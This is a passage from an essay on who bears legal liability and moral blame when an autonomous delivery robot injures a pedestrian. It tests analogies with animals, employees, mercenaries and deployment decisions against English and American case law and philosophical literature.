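- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any damage it did cause was likely to be severe.
- That likelihood was due to a characteristic which animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
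- The keeper knew of the characteristic, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

The second requirement has caused a lot of trouble, and the Court of Appeal has called the drafting "grotesque". The leading decision is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in 1996, something that was never identified terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They flattened an electric fence and a wooden one and fled for about a mile to a main road, where one ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected the claim that the owners, Dr and Mrs Henley, had fenced the field badly.

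The Henleys still had to pay. Bolting is normal for horses only when something has badly frightened them, and the majority held that it was therefore a characteristic found "in particular circumstances". According to Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* (2016), two of the five judges disagreed, and in 2009 the government consulted on changing the Act, but no reform followed.

The same requirement defeated a claim in the High Court case *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022). A taxi hit a loose mare on a dual carriageway before dawn, and the mare came through the roof onto an 18-year-old passenger, who suffered a severe brain injury. The judge found that the mare had probably been standing still and calm when the taxi hit her. The injuries were therefore caused by the presence of a large, heavy animal on the road, not by a dangerous tendency, so her owner was not liable under the Act.

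### The rules applied to the delivery robot

None of these rules governs machines, but each gives an answer for the invented robot if one treats it as an animal.

If the law treated the robot like an animal of a dangerous species, the operating company, as its owner, would have to pay for the broken wrist whatever it knew and however careful it had been. This would close any gap in liability. But the category requires that severe damage be likely, and a cooler-sized robot moving at walking pace fits it poorly. Trudy Perez's alleged spinal fracture shows that such robots may do serious harm, but a driverless lorry would fit much better.

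If the robot counts as a domestic animal, the pedestrian must meet the three English requirements. She can probably meet the first, because "likely" here means reasonably to be expected, and a machine that passes blind gaps at full speed can be expected to hit someone. She can probably meet the second as well. The robot did something dangerous in the particular circumstance of a blocked pavement, as frightened horses do when they bolt, whereas Lowri was simply a heavy object in the way.

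The pedestrian would struggle to meet the third requirement, because nobody at either company had seen a robot make that move. English courts accept a keeper's general knowledge of the species in place of knowledge about the individual animal, so a horse's owner need only know that horses bolt when badly frightened. There is little general knowledge about a new machine. The pedestrian would need to describe the characteristic broadly, for instance as a tendency to take gaps without slowing, and then show that somebody in the control room had noticed it. The supervisor's knowledge would count as the company's if she was its employee and had charge of the robots in that role.

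New York's strict liability rule is easier for an injured person to use, because it covers what the owner should have known. Records of a robot braking hard near pedestrians, or of supervisors pressing its stop button beside parked vehicles, could serve the same purpose as the postal workers' evidence about the dog. A company that kept such records and never read them would be in much the same position as an owner who was at home while the dog threw itself at the window.

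She could also claim negligence, arguing that a careful company would have hired more supervisors, kept the robots off obstructed streets or capped their speed near blind spots. The New York judges' point about incentives is important here, because if only actual knowledge counted, a robot company could protect itself in court by testing less. Holding the company to what it should have known removes that incentive.

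The comparison with trained animals largely leaves out the developer. Under the English Act, a keeper is a person who owns the animal or has it in his possession, so by analogy a developer who has sold the robot is not its keeper. Yet the developer had the best chance of finding the fault before anybody was hurt.

### Made or merely trained

Johnson and Verdicchio's *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018) begins from this difference. They accept that robots and animals have things in common and that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but they deny that the comparison is a good reason to hold anyone liable. A dog's owner trains a natural creature that already existed, whereas people create the whole robot. Engineers have complete knowledge of its circuits, they write, and human coders wrote its software. Even a machine that learns depends on people to set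 it up and train it. Negligence and strict liability apply to robots because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability, so the comparison with animals is unnecessary.

The legal philosopher John Danaher answers two objections to comparing robots with animals in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). He doubts that the line between natural and artificial matters, since engineers also start from materials and techniques they did not invent, and people have bred dogs selectively for many generations. He also doubts that anyone has complete knowledge of a robot, because large teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. Even complete knowledge of a mechanism would not make someone responsible for what it does. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and nobody holds them responsible for its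 behavior.

Danaher has the stronger argument about knowledge, because nobody wrote the weights that sent the delivery robot behind the van. His worm example is weaker. The biologists didn't make the worms or release them among people, so they may be innocent for reasons unrelated to how much they know.

Danaher's most interesting reply is about how much control we demand from an animal's owner. The neuroscientist José Delgado once used a radio transmitter and electrodes in a bull's brain to stop it from charging at him. Farmers could in principle do the same with every bull, but the law does not require it, mainly, Danaher thinks, because it would be cruel. The control we demand from an owner therefore depends partly on what we owe the animal.

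Danaher uses this to defend the comparison, because it shows a connection between moral status and responsibility. It supports a stricter standard for the delivery robot than for dogs. Nobody thinks it cruel to fit the robot with a stop button, slow it to a crawl near vans, or wipe its policy and start again. Shutting a dog in a cage all day to prevent bites wrongs the dog, but a company wrongs nobody by keeping its robots in the depot until they pass another month of tests, unless the robots have moral status. Danaher would settle that question by looking at how the robots behave.

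Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, also thinks that the difference between making and training matters. She is responding to the philosopher John Sullins, who described a guide dog as part of a network that includes its breeder, trainer and user, and suggested that the dog deserves some of the credit. Balogh agrees that the dog can bear a share of the responsibility, because it had a nature before anyone trained it. But she argues that a robot's behaviour comes entirely from human design, even when it learns, because people set the conditions under which it learns. She concludes that responsibility should always fall on the human innovator or user.

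Balogh's argument about dogs is hard to accept. Humans have shaped a tiger's nature even less than a guide dog's, and nobody concludes that tigers are more to blame for what they do. On robots, Balogh moves too quickly from the fact that people caused the behaviour to the claim that they are responsible for it. But Balogh is right to worry that people might use talk of the machine's agency to hide their own part in a harm.

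Still, it matters that people make robots, even if their knowledge of them is incomplete, because the developer had choices that no dog breeder has. It could have raised the penalty for touching a pedestrian, placed parked vans on the simulated pavements, or added a hand-written rule to slow down wherever the cameras could not see. It could also have tested the finished policy on ten thousand simulated vans in an afternoon, which no trainer can do with a puppy. Johnson and Verdicchio's objection therefore weakens the analogy but doesn't support Matthias's argument, since if a dog's owner has enough control to be responsible, the people behind the robot have more.

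### Fleets, updates and unfamiliar machines

In The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons*, the naval officer Matthew Hipple treats the differences between individual dogs as an argument for machines. Training a dog is difficult and imperfect, its instincts may override the training at a critical moment, and the trainer has to start again with the next animal. Once engineers have built a good machine, they can mass-produce it.

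Robots that run the same learned policy also share its faults. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre comes up once in 10,000 days of operation. A dog with such a habit would probably die without showing it, since 10,000 days is more than 27 years. A fleet of 2,700 identical robots, as many as Starship has, would show it about every four days. Insurers already worry about this kind of risk in autonomous cars, according to Robohub's *Law abiding robots*. An insurer of ordinary dogs can expect a fairly steady number of bites each year, but a single flaw in a shared policy could produce many claims at once.

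Copying also means that the first collision behind a van is evidence about every robot that runs the same policy, while a dog's bite reveals very little about the dog next door. A rule based on known propensities could therefore become strict very quickly for robots, because one report would put the owners of the whole fleet on notice, provided it reached them. An operating company in another city may never hear of the accident unless the developer passes the report on, and under the English Act, only the knowledge of the keeper and the keeper's employees counts. A sensible version for robots would require developers to share such reports and would count what the developer knows against the developer.

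The idea of a keeper in English law also doesn't fit a developer who can still change a robot's behaviour after selling it. A breeder can't alter a dog after selling it, so it makes sense for responsibility to pass to the new keeper. But a developer may be able to send a new policy to every robot overnight. The operating company's staff might have spent months learning how the robots behave at blocked pavements, and then find that this experience no longer applies.

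If a horse bolts although its owner was careful, the law can only make the owner or the victim bear the loss, because a horse has no manufacturer. A robot does. *Liability for Robots* proposes "manufacturer residual liability", under which operators and victims bear the cost of their own negligence and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen when nobody was negligent. This would give manufacturers a reason to spend money on safer designs, an incentive that has no counterpart in evolution. Under that rule, the developer would pay for the broken wrist if the operating company and the pedestrian had both been careful. Product liability statutes already cover some of the same accidents on different legal grounds.

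The last difference is that people have long experience with animals. Hipple cites some 2,600 years of war dogs as a reason not to fear autonomous weapons, but in that time people learned about dogs, not about machines. Most adults know what a growl means and that it is unwise to run from a strange dog or stand behind a nervous horse. Pedestrians have no such knowledge of delivery robots. The robot gave the pedestrian no sign that it was about to come round the van, and the people who deployed it had not seen it make that move before either.

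In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls set out two views of whether it was fair for the Henleys to bear the loss, and left the choice to Parliament. On one view, people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. On the other, everyone must accept the ordinary risks of commonly kept animals as part of the give and take of life. The second view is much less convincing for a machine that appeared on pavements a few years ago for the benefit of a company and its customers. A pedestrian may reasonably say that she never agreed to that give and take. If the English test of domestication applied to robots, strict liability could be heavy while they were rare and lighten as people got used to them, which seems about right.

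### Blame or only liability

The defence card also contains the stronger claim that with a pet, a police dog or a combat dog "there are no circumstances in which there is an issue with accountability". The English cases contradict this. In Clark v Bowlt (2006), a horse moved into a passing car while being ridden. According to the High Court's later summary, the Court of Appeal decided that this was an unlikely mischance for which nobody was to blame and that the Act imposed no liability.

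Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes another claim that failed. The claimant fell when a horse shied sharply to one side on a training gallop. The judge could find only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and declined to guess further.

When a claim against an owner fails, someone else may still have been responsible. Lowri's owner had left the mare with a woman who ran a retirement livery, and a magistrates' court had convicted that woman over the horses' escape. But Chance's collision seems to be what the card rules out.

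Identifying a police dog's handler does not guarantee the victim a remedy. If an American officer sends a dog after a burglar and it bites a neighbour asleep in a garden shed, the neighbour may be unable to get damages from the officer, even though everyone knows whose dog it was and who released it. The doctrine of qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established rights. The dog's independence has little to do with this, since the same doctrine protects officers who use force themselves.

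Animal law most reliably provides someone to pay. The clearest example is the Henleys, who had to compensate Mirvahedy even though a judge had rejected the claim that they were careless. It would have been odd for him to resent them for the harm. The *Animals Act 1971* requires courts to treat the damage as due to the keeper's fault for the purposes of certain other statutes, which would be unnecessary if every liable keeper were at fault.

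An owner is to blame only if they did something wrong, such as opening the door with a snarling dog loose in the hall. The dog's independence does not excuse that. This part of the analogy works against Matthias, because it shows that people can be blameworthy for failing to restrain something even when they could not predict exactly what it would do, including when, whom or where on the body a dog would bite. That makes it much harder for the delivery robot companies to defend themselves by saying that nobody foresaw this van.

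The analogy gives no grounds for blaming anyone where there was no such failure. If the developer tested well and the operating company staffed its control room properly, the pedestrian is at best in Mirvahedy's position, where her costs are paid but she has nobody to resent.

A defender of the analogy could reply that this is not a gap, because hardly anyone feels that somebody must be to blame when a terrified horse bolts. That may be true of horses, but the robot was doing a courier's job when it cut behind the van, and a courier would have been responsible. The Henleys' horses on the Exeter road had not replaced a person who might have been to blame.

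## The case from employees, mercenaries and other agents

If a human courier had carelessly cut behind the van and broken the pedestrian's wrist, she could have claimed compensation from his employer. The employer would have had to pay even if it had chosen a competent courier, trained him well and told him to slow down at blind spots. This is vicarious liability, in which one party is liable for a wrong committed by another who acts for it.

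An employer gives a courier an address and lets him make the small decisions along the way, since specifying them all would defeat the purpose of hiring him. Courts have therefore long held principals, the people for whom agents act, liable for agents' acts that the principals neither ordered nor foresaw. Several lawyers think the same should hold when the agent is a machine with a learned policy. If they are right, the lack of control that Matthias describes does not create a gap in liability, though it may still create one in blame.

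### How vicarious liability works

In a common-law court, an injured person who wants an employer to pay for an employee's act usually has to establish three things:

1. **The relationship.** The person who caused the harm was the defendant's employee, or another agent whose physical conduct the defendant had a right to control. Someone who hires an independent firm and leaves the method to it is generally not liable for that firm's carelessness. The café that sold the lunch would therefore not normally pay for a mistake by the delivery company.
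2. **The wrong.** The employee did something for which he would be liable himself, such as carelessly running into someone.
3. **The scope of the task.** He did it in the course of his job. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a delivery truck that damages a parked car. The employer is liable if the driver was on his rounds, but not if he had taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic.

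Nothing on this list requires the employer to be at fault. If the employer was also careless itself, for instance by hiring a courier with a record of dangerous riding or by setting a schedule that nobody could meet safely, that is a separate ground for a claim. The employer can defeat that claim by showing that it took reasonable care, but the same evidence is no defence to a vicarious claim.

The supervisor in the invented case is an ordinary employee, so if she was careless, the operating company would be vicariously liable and no theory about robots would be needed. If the company was careless in giving her twelve machines, it would itself be at fault. Comparing the robot to an employee matters only if she and the company were both careful and the robot still did something that would have been careless if a human courier had done it.

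### Lior's proposal

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) proposes that the law treat AI systems as agents and hold their human principals liable under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the usual American name for an employer's vicarious liability. A machine owns nothing, so a victim who won a case against it would collect nothing. Its principal can buy insurance, pay for better training and decide how much to use the machine. Lior thinks the principal's control over how much the machine is used is a good reason for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that uses delivery robots only has to consider whether it runs each delivery carefully. If it must pay for the injuries its robots cause however careful it was, it also has a reason to consider sending fewer of them out at lunchtime.

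The hard part is identifying the principal. Lior compares an Israeli statute, which focuses on the mission and who sent the agent on it, with the American approach, which focuses on who controls the agent. She prefers the American approach because a machine is somebody's agent for as long as it is switched on, whatever task it is doing. If several people control it at once, she would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full damages from any of them.

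One of her examples is based on a security robot that ran over a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016. If the mall owned the robot, ran it and chose its patrol route, the mall is the principal. If the designer already knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software, the designer is a principal too, since the mall could not have updated it.

By this test, the operating company is a principal of the delivery robot, since it chose the streets and supervised the machine. The developer is arguably one too, because its reward and simulator shaped the manoeuvre. Lior opposes naming the principal in advance and would have such questions settled after each accident. This makes her rule adaptable, but it weakens her argument about incentives, because two companies that each expect the other to pay may both spend too little on safety.

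### Whether a machine can commit a wrong

Vicarious liability transfers a wrong from the employee to the employer. If a careful courier hits somebody who jumps out from behind a van, he has done nothing wrong and his employer owes nothing. Lior quotes a Washington, D.C. court's holding that the master's liability "is limited to that of the servant". A robot has no intentions and cannot be careless in the way a person can, so there seems to be no wrong to transfer. Chinen (2016) also points out a formal obstacle in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to be a "person", meaning someone or something with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations.

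Lior replies that the principal of a machine is primarily liable, meaning liable in its own right, and that nobody has to find a wrong by the machine first. She acknowledges that this affects insurance, since a policy may cover vicarious liability and exclude primary liability. A larger problem is that her view removes a limit that protects employers. If no wrong is necessary, the operating company might have to pay when a running pedestrian trips over a stationary robot, although it would not have to pay if the pedestrian tripped over a human courier who was standing still.

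Lior concedes that the analogy has "something inherently false" about it and that some people would find a plain strict liability rule clearer. She defends it because it lets judges reason about an unfamiliar machine in terms they already know. That benefit is modest, and it is smaller still if judges have to ignore one of the doctrine's three elements.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would judge AI programs by objective standards, as negligence law already judges people. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would have, and his actual thoughts don't excuse him. Where a rule depends on intention, Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The resulting duties would fall on the people and companies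 that design, train and use the program.

They add that people should not have a reduced duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. In the case of the broken wrist, a careful courier would have slowed down before coming round a van that hid the other side of the pavement. The robot didn't, so under this principle the company that sent it should pay, whatever calculation produced the movement.

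Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law can do without a guilty mind here. Requiring one mainly protects human freedom, which a program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood that the words would put others in fear, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech. This reasoning is convincing about the program but less so about its owner, who may well publish less if the standard becomes stricter. That objection hardly matters when a machine injures someone on a pavement, where carelessness has always been enough for liability.

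However, Ayres and Balkin's proposal is ambiguous about whose conduct a court should judge. A court could compare the robot's conduct with that of a careful courier, or ask whether the people behind the robot took reasonable care in designing, training and using it. Ayres and Balkin move between these tests, but they choose the second in their main example, in which a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and hold its designers liable if they had been negligent.

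In the hard version of the delivery case, where the developer tested thoroughly and the operating company staffed its control room sensibly, the pedestrian wins under the first test and loses under the second. The second test only restates the ordinary duty not to be negligent, and leaves her in the position that worried Matthias. The first is the true counterpart of vicarious liability, and it follows more naturally from the principle that nobody should be able to lower their duty by replacing a person with a machine.

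A comparison with a careful human works best when the machine does a human job with roughly human abilities. A robot might stop faster than any courier and yet fail to recognise a child in a costume. It is unclear whether a court should call the robot careless for failing to brake when no human would have had the chance. Its owner may also ask for credit if it has fewer accidents than couriers overall. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average gets no "moral discount" when he does something wrong. The same seems true of compensation. A good safety record is a reason to use the robots, but it doesn't justify denying this pedestrian compensation for her injured wrist.

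### What counts as a frolic

Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of the job when the act is part of an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lior thinks no act of an AI system meets this description, because a machine, unlike a human employee, has no life apart from work. She instead sees a risk of "excessive loyalty", in which a machine takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. She cites an observer's account of humanoid robots that were asked to touch the left ear with the right hand, most of which tried to reach it through the head.

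Chinen describes an analogy in which a self-driving car is like a chauffeur, and its owner is responsible for harm it causes while doing its job. He allows for the possibility of a frolic, in which the car's behaviour takes it outside that job. If the owner then escapes liability, the victim could turn to the manufacturer for designing a car capable of such behaviour.

The robot's move behind the van is an easy case, because it was a way of getting lunch to a customer quickly. Suppose instead that the robot finds the pavement blocked, turns into a car park and drives in circles, because its training rewarded forward speed, and that it hits someone there. Employers escape liability for an employee's frolic because the employee was pursuing his own ends and can still be sued himself. The robot has no ends of its own and cannot be sued, so Lior is right that the operating company should not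 escape liability, even though the circling did not serve its business. Chinen's suggestion also gives the victim a claim against the developer.

"Loyalty" is still a misleading word for what a learned policy does. The operating company wants lunches delivered without injuries, but the policy reflects the developer's reward formula, which the company may never have seen. An ordinary employee has no built-in instructions from a third party. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the developer of an AI agent as a third person in the relationship between user and agent, because the developer sets the limits on the user's orders. This supports treating the developer as a second principal, even when the operating company alone decides where the robot goes.

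Interference by outsiders is a better reason to limit the owner's liability. If a hacker takes over the robot and drives it into someone, Lior regards the hacker as the robot's principal during the attack. Since hackers are hard to find, she would usually make the designer or manufacturer pay rather than the owner, who could have done little to prevent the attack.

### The slave's fund and the electronic person

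If principals must pay for everything their machines do, one bad decision by a machine could bankrupt them. Chinen reports that the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo thinks people have a claim not to be ruined this way. Pagallo also denies that a person is responsible for all of a robot's actions just because they delegated some authority to it.

Pagallo finds a model in ancient Rome. Roman law classed slaves as property, yet some managed estates, ran banks and made contracts that bound their masters. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund of money or property that the slave managed but the master still owned. People who did business with the slave could claim against the fund, and in most cases the master owed nothing beyond its value. The arrangement worked somewhat like a limited company, protecting the master from ruin and giving the slave's trading partners some assurance of payment.

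Suppose a shop gives a purchasing program a fund of $50,000, and the program orders $80,000 worth of umbrellas. Under a modern peculium, the supplier could collect $50,000 from the fund and nothing more from the shop. This is reasonably fair, because the supplier could have checked the size of the fund before accepting the order.

A pedestrian has no such opportunity. If the delivery robot's fund held $20,000 and her losses came to $60,000, she would bear the other $40,000 herself, though she had never agreed to deal with the business. Pagallo suggests that the limit might extend to injuries if owners also had to buy insurance, so the fairness of his scheme depends on how much insurance the law requires. Arizona requires at least $100,000 for each delivery robot, which might easily cover a wrist injury but fall far short of the losses from a spinal injury.

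Other proposals would make the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a machine could be sued without having the right to vote. The paper uses ships as its model. If a ship causes damage and its owners do not appear, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize the operating capital of an AI agent whose owner had died or could not be found.

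This is a sensible way to deal with ownerless agents, but it doesn't require personhood. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that lawsuits against objects are a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. In one American case from 1828, the defendant was 422 casks of wine. The court needed authority to decide who would get the wine, and it did not hold the casks responsible.

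Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person that debates about AI often confuse. One is the corporation, which the law creates and can dissolve. The other is the human being, who is already a person and whom the law recognises through what the United Nations calls legal identity, which brings rights such as those to life and due process. Alexander and colleagues argue that the law may become incoherent if it keeps treating some advanced future systems as objects, for example when people want to marry robots or leave them money. This problem does not arise for a machine that only turns pictures into movements.

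The main objection to making a robot a legal person, like a corporation, is that it would shield the owner. If the robot owes the pedestrian $60,000 and has $20,000, the operating company can keep its profits and tell her to sue the robot. The company could also choose how little to put in each robot's fund. It is also unclear whom a court would summon. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Those people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving it legal status would not provide one.

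Asaro adds that it is unclear whether the person would be a single robot or every copy of the same program. For a fleet of 2,700 robots that share a policy, this would determine whether the pedestrian could claim against one robot's small fund or the funds of the whole fleet.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can get the practical benefits of personhood without granting it. They separate whether something is a legal person from how the law attributes its conduct to legal persons. Attribution "can operate without status", as the law firm Jones Walker summarizes the paper. Attribution is clearly enough for the delivery robot, because the operating company exists and can pay. A fund could still be useful if the law treated it as a minimum. The pedestrian would then receive $20,000 quickly and claim the other $40,000 from the company. Owners would lose the protection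 that Pagallo wanted for them, but they could insure themselves against ruin, as employers do.

### Mercenaries and blame

An employer who pays for a mistake by a carefully chosen employee may have done nothing wrong. Mercenaries are a harder comparison, because a government that hires them may share the blame for what they do as well as the cost. The government chooses the war and the general aim, while the mercenaries decide whom to shoot. Baker uses mercenaries, alongside war dogs, as a model for autonomous weapons.

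Baker starts with three complaints about mercenaries that later philosophers have drawn from Machiavelli: they are not bloodthirsty enough, they may be tempted to seize power, and they fight for the wrong motives. Baker replies that a lack of bloodthirstiness is at worst a weakness, not a moral failing, and that national armies are at least as tempted by power. The third complaint is more serious for mercenaries, but it is awkward to apply to machines, because a robot fights for neither money nor a just cause.

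Baker's *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, an earlier thesis, analyzes such companies using agency theory, which studies how a principal can get an agent with different interests to do what the principal wants. One chapter covers monitoring and punishment. A government can also monitor a machine, but punishing one that cannot suffer makes little sense.

This difference limits what the comparison can prove. A government whose mercenaries massacre a village cannot excuse itself by saying that it never ordered a massacre if it knew the company had done such things before. An army that buys a weapon with a known record of attacking civilians is in the same position, and so is a delivery company that ignores reports of its robots speeding past blind spots. In each case, the principal is at fault for its own choice. But if the government chose the mercenaries carefully,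 trained them in the laws of war and watched them closely, most people would blame the mercenaries alone. If a machine took their place, there might be nobody to blame. The comparison therefore supports blaming careless principals, but it does not refute Sparrow's argument about careful ones.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke try to hold careful principals responsible too. They argue that a right to act freely in society belongs only to those who can recognise the same right in others and be blamed for violating it. Machines can do neither, so they have no such right. A machine that acts for someone therefore acts under a right lent by its user, and the user is responsible for what it does. This responsibility exists before the machine moves, so it doesn't matter that the user could not predict the movement. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect this rule to make people use machines more responsibly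 and, indirectly, to push manufacturers towards safer ones.

The argument explains well why a user cannot disown the machine, but it gives too little reason to blame the user. People who exercise their own right to freedom are not to blame for every harm that results. If a manager of the operating company had walked round the van with reasonable care and still bumped into the pedestrian, nobody would have reason to resent her. It is hard to see why she should be to blame if she lends the same right to a well-tested robot.

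Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke use a similar idea to criticise the view that people are responsible for whatever they knowingly risk. Someone who goes on holiday knowing she might be mugged is not responsible if she is. The operating company could say that it too only took a known and reasonable risk. The obvious reply is that the company, unlike the holidaymaker, put other people at risk.

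## The case that people answer for the decision to deploy

Although nobody chose the robot's move behind the van, the operating company chose to put a machine that might make such a move on a busy pavement, when it could have left it in the depot. Several philosophers think that this choice can make someone responsible for what follows, even if nobody could have predicted the particular manoeuvre. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that regulators could hold people responsible because they chose to use AI for the job.

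In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the factory's robots redesign the car to do without it instead of stopping. Calderonio argues that the robots are still only carrying out a process that a human started. He applies the same reasoning to Sparrow's autonomous weapon. The commander could choose whether to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so people can blame her if it kills the wrong person.

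This view makes it too easy to be at fault. Everyone who starts a car knows that cars sometimes hit people, yet a careful driver isn't always to blame when her car hits someone. Calderonio concedes that full responsibility for the redesigned car "may be too much" for the person who presses the button. That person may not have made the decision to deploy. If a depot worker switches the robots on each morning because it is her job, the managers who chose the streets and the staffing are the ones who deployed them. A workable version of the view has to explain what the deployer controls and when it is wrong to deploy.

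### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, starts from a demanding definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur otherwise. If she orders a reliable machine to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls that bombing.

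Suppose she instead orders the machine to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She did not control that bombing, because in many similar situations the machine would have attacked something else, or nothing. But she controlled a broader outcome, in which the machine patrols and bombs some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. Without her order there would have been no risk of a bombing, and he argues that control over the risk satisfies the control condition.

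By the same reasoning, the operating company controlled whether its robots exposed people on that street to any risk at lunchtime, even though it did not control whether one hit this pedestrian. Matthias would object that a company with only a vague warning can do nothing except keep its robots indoors. Himmelreich thinks having that option is enough for responsibility, provided the choice is a real one. The company had a real choice, but the supervisor had much less of one, because twelve robots were already assigned to her when she came on shift.

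Himmelreich sets out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander did not control this particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this particular bombing.

Some philosophers reject the first claim by adopting a weaker definition of control. Others reject the second, for example because they accept moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Himmelreich rejects the third, holding that the commander is responsible for taking a risk and not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. He can therefore accept both his opponents' principle about control and a strict reading of it.

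However, the only outcome the commander controls is that the machine bombs some targets or none. This is bound to happen once the machine is on patrol, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether to deploy. A commander who deploys a superb machine has as much control of this kind as one who deploys a dreadful machine. The difference between the two commanders must lie in what they knew about the risk and why they took it.

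Himmelreich addresses the knowledge condition only briefly, near the end of his argument. He says that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that armies test their weapons before using them. He adds that people plausibly have to meet a higher standard of knowledge when more is at stake. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, and it isn't, because it's not enough for a company to know that robots sometimes hit people. The same is true of bicycles. The company also needs some idea of how often and where this will happen, and how much testing can reveal about a learned policy is partly an empirical matter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that rules that rely on people's foresight and control may become "increasingly unworkable".

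### How reliable a machine has to be

Simpson and Müller offer a way to tell good deployment decisions from bad ones. They define a machine's tolerance level as how reliable it ought to be. Whoever sets this level must weigh the cost of building a better machine against the machine's value, the expected harm from its failures, and how that harm is distributed among people.

The bridge example shows how responsibility depends on whether something fails within its tolerance level, meaning in conditions it should have withstood. If a bridge marked for 5 tons collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses under a lighter load because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too low, and could not reasonably have known this, the responsibility is public.

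Suppose that a city requires delivery robots to slow down at at least 999 out of every 1,000 blind spots. The developer is at fault if its robots do worse than that, and the operating company is at fault if it uses them on streets that the manual rules out. The city is at fault if it set a careless standard or never checked that the robots met it. But if the standard was justified and everyone met it, the van may have been the one blind spot in 1,000 where the standard allows a robot not to slow down, and then nobody is to blame.

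Investigators cannot tell from one collision which of these happened. Simpson and Müller make the same point about the malaria drug Mefloquine. If it is acceptable for one patient in 1,000 to hallucinate, regulators cannot judge whether the drug is good enough from a single patient who does. They need figures for everyone who took it. To investigate the broken wrist, people would likewise need the record of the whole fleet. Simpson and Müller add that the drug's maker may owe the patient compensation even if it was right to sell the drug.

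A standard can also save lives overall and be unfair. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but it puts a minority in greater danger for the sake of everyone else.

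They therefore set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must pose less risk to civilians on the other side than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Delivery robots on pavements raise the same problem of fairness, because customers get the deliveries while pedestrians who ordered nothing bear much of the risk. Suppose bicycle couriers in one district injure ten pedestrians a year, and robots making the same deliveries would injure four. The robots are an improvement by the first condition. But if they are so cheap that deliveries triple, they will injure twelve pedestrians a year, and pedestrians will be worse off even though each delivery is safer.

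### A worked example of negligence

Deployers also have to decide which precautions to pay for. Under a simple cost-benefit test, a deployer is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose an extra lunchtime supervisor would cost the operating company $40,000 a year. She would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a collision that kills or permanently disables someone, and the company puts the value of that harm at $5 million. The expected loss without her is

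0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000 a year.

The precaution costs eight times what it is expected to save, so the company is not negligent if it does without her. Doing without her would be negligent if the chance of the collision were above 8 in 1,000, or if she cost less than $5,000.

The company still has about a 2% chance of at least one such collision in twenty years. If 1,000 companies make the same reasonable choice, they will have about one a year among them.

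The answer also depends on whose decision it is. Suppose the developer could provide the same protection to 100 such companies by improving the policy that runs on their robots, also for $40,000 a year. The improvement would prevent expected losses of $500,000, so leaving it out would be negligent. The developer may therefore have been obliged to prevent a harm that no operating company had to prevent.

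The test counts a dollar spent by the company and a dollar lost by a pedestrian as equal, although only the company profits from the robots. Simpson and Müller seem to ask for more, since hiring another supervisor is feasible. But they also say that building a bridge strong enough for a flood expected once in 300 years would waste resources. They presumably mean that the risk must be as low as feasible at a reasonable cost, which leaves open how much a company has to spend.

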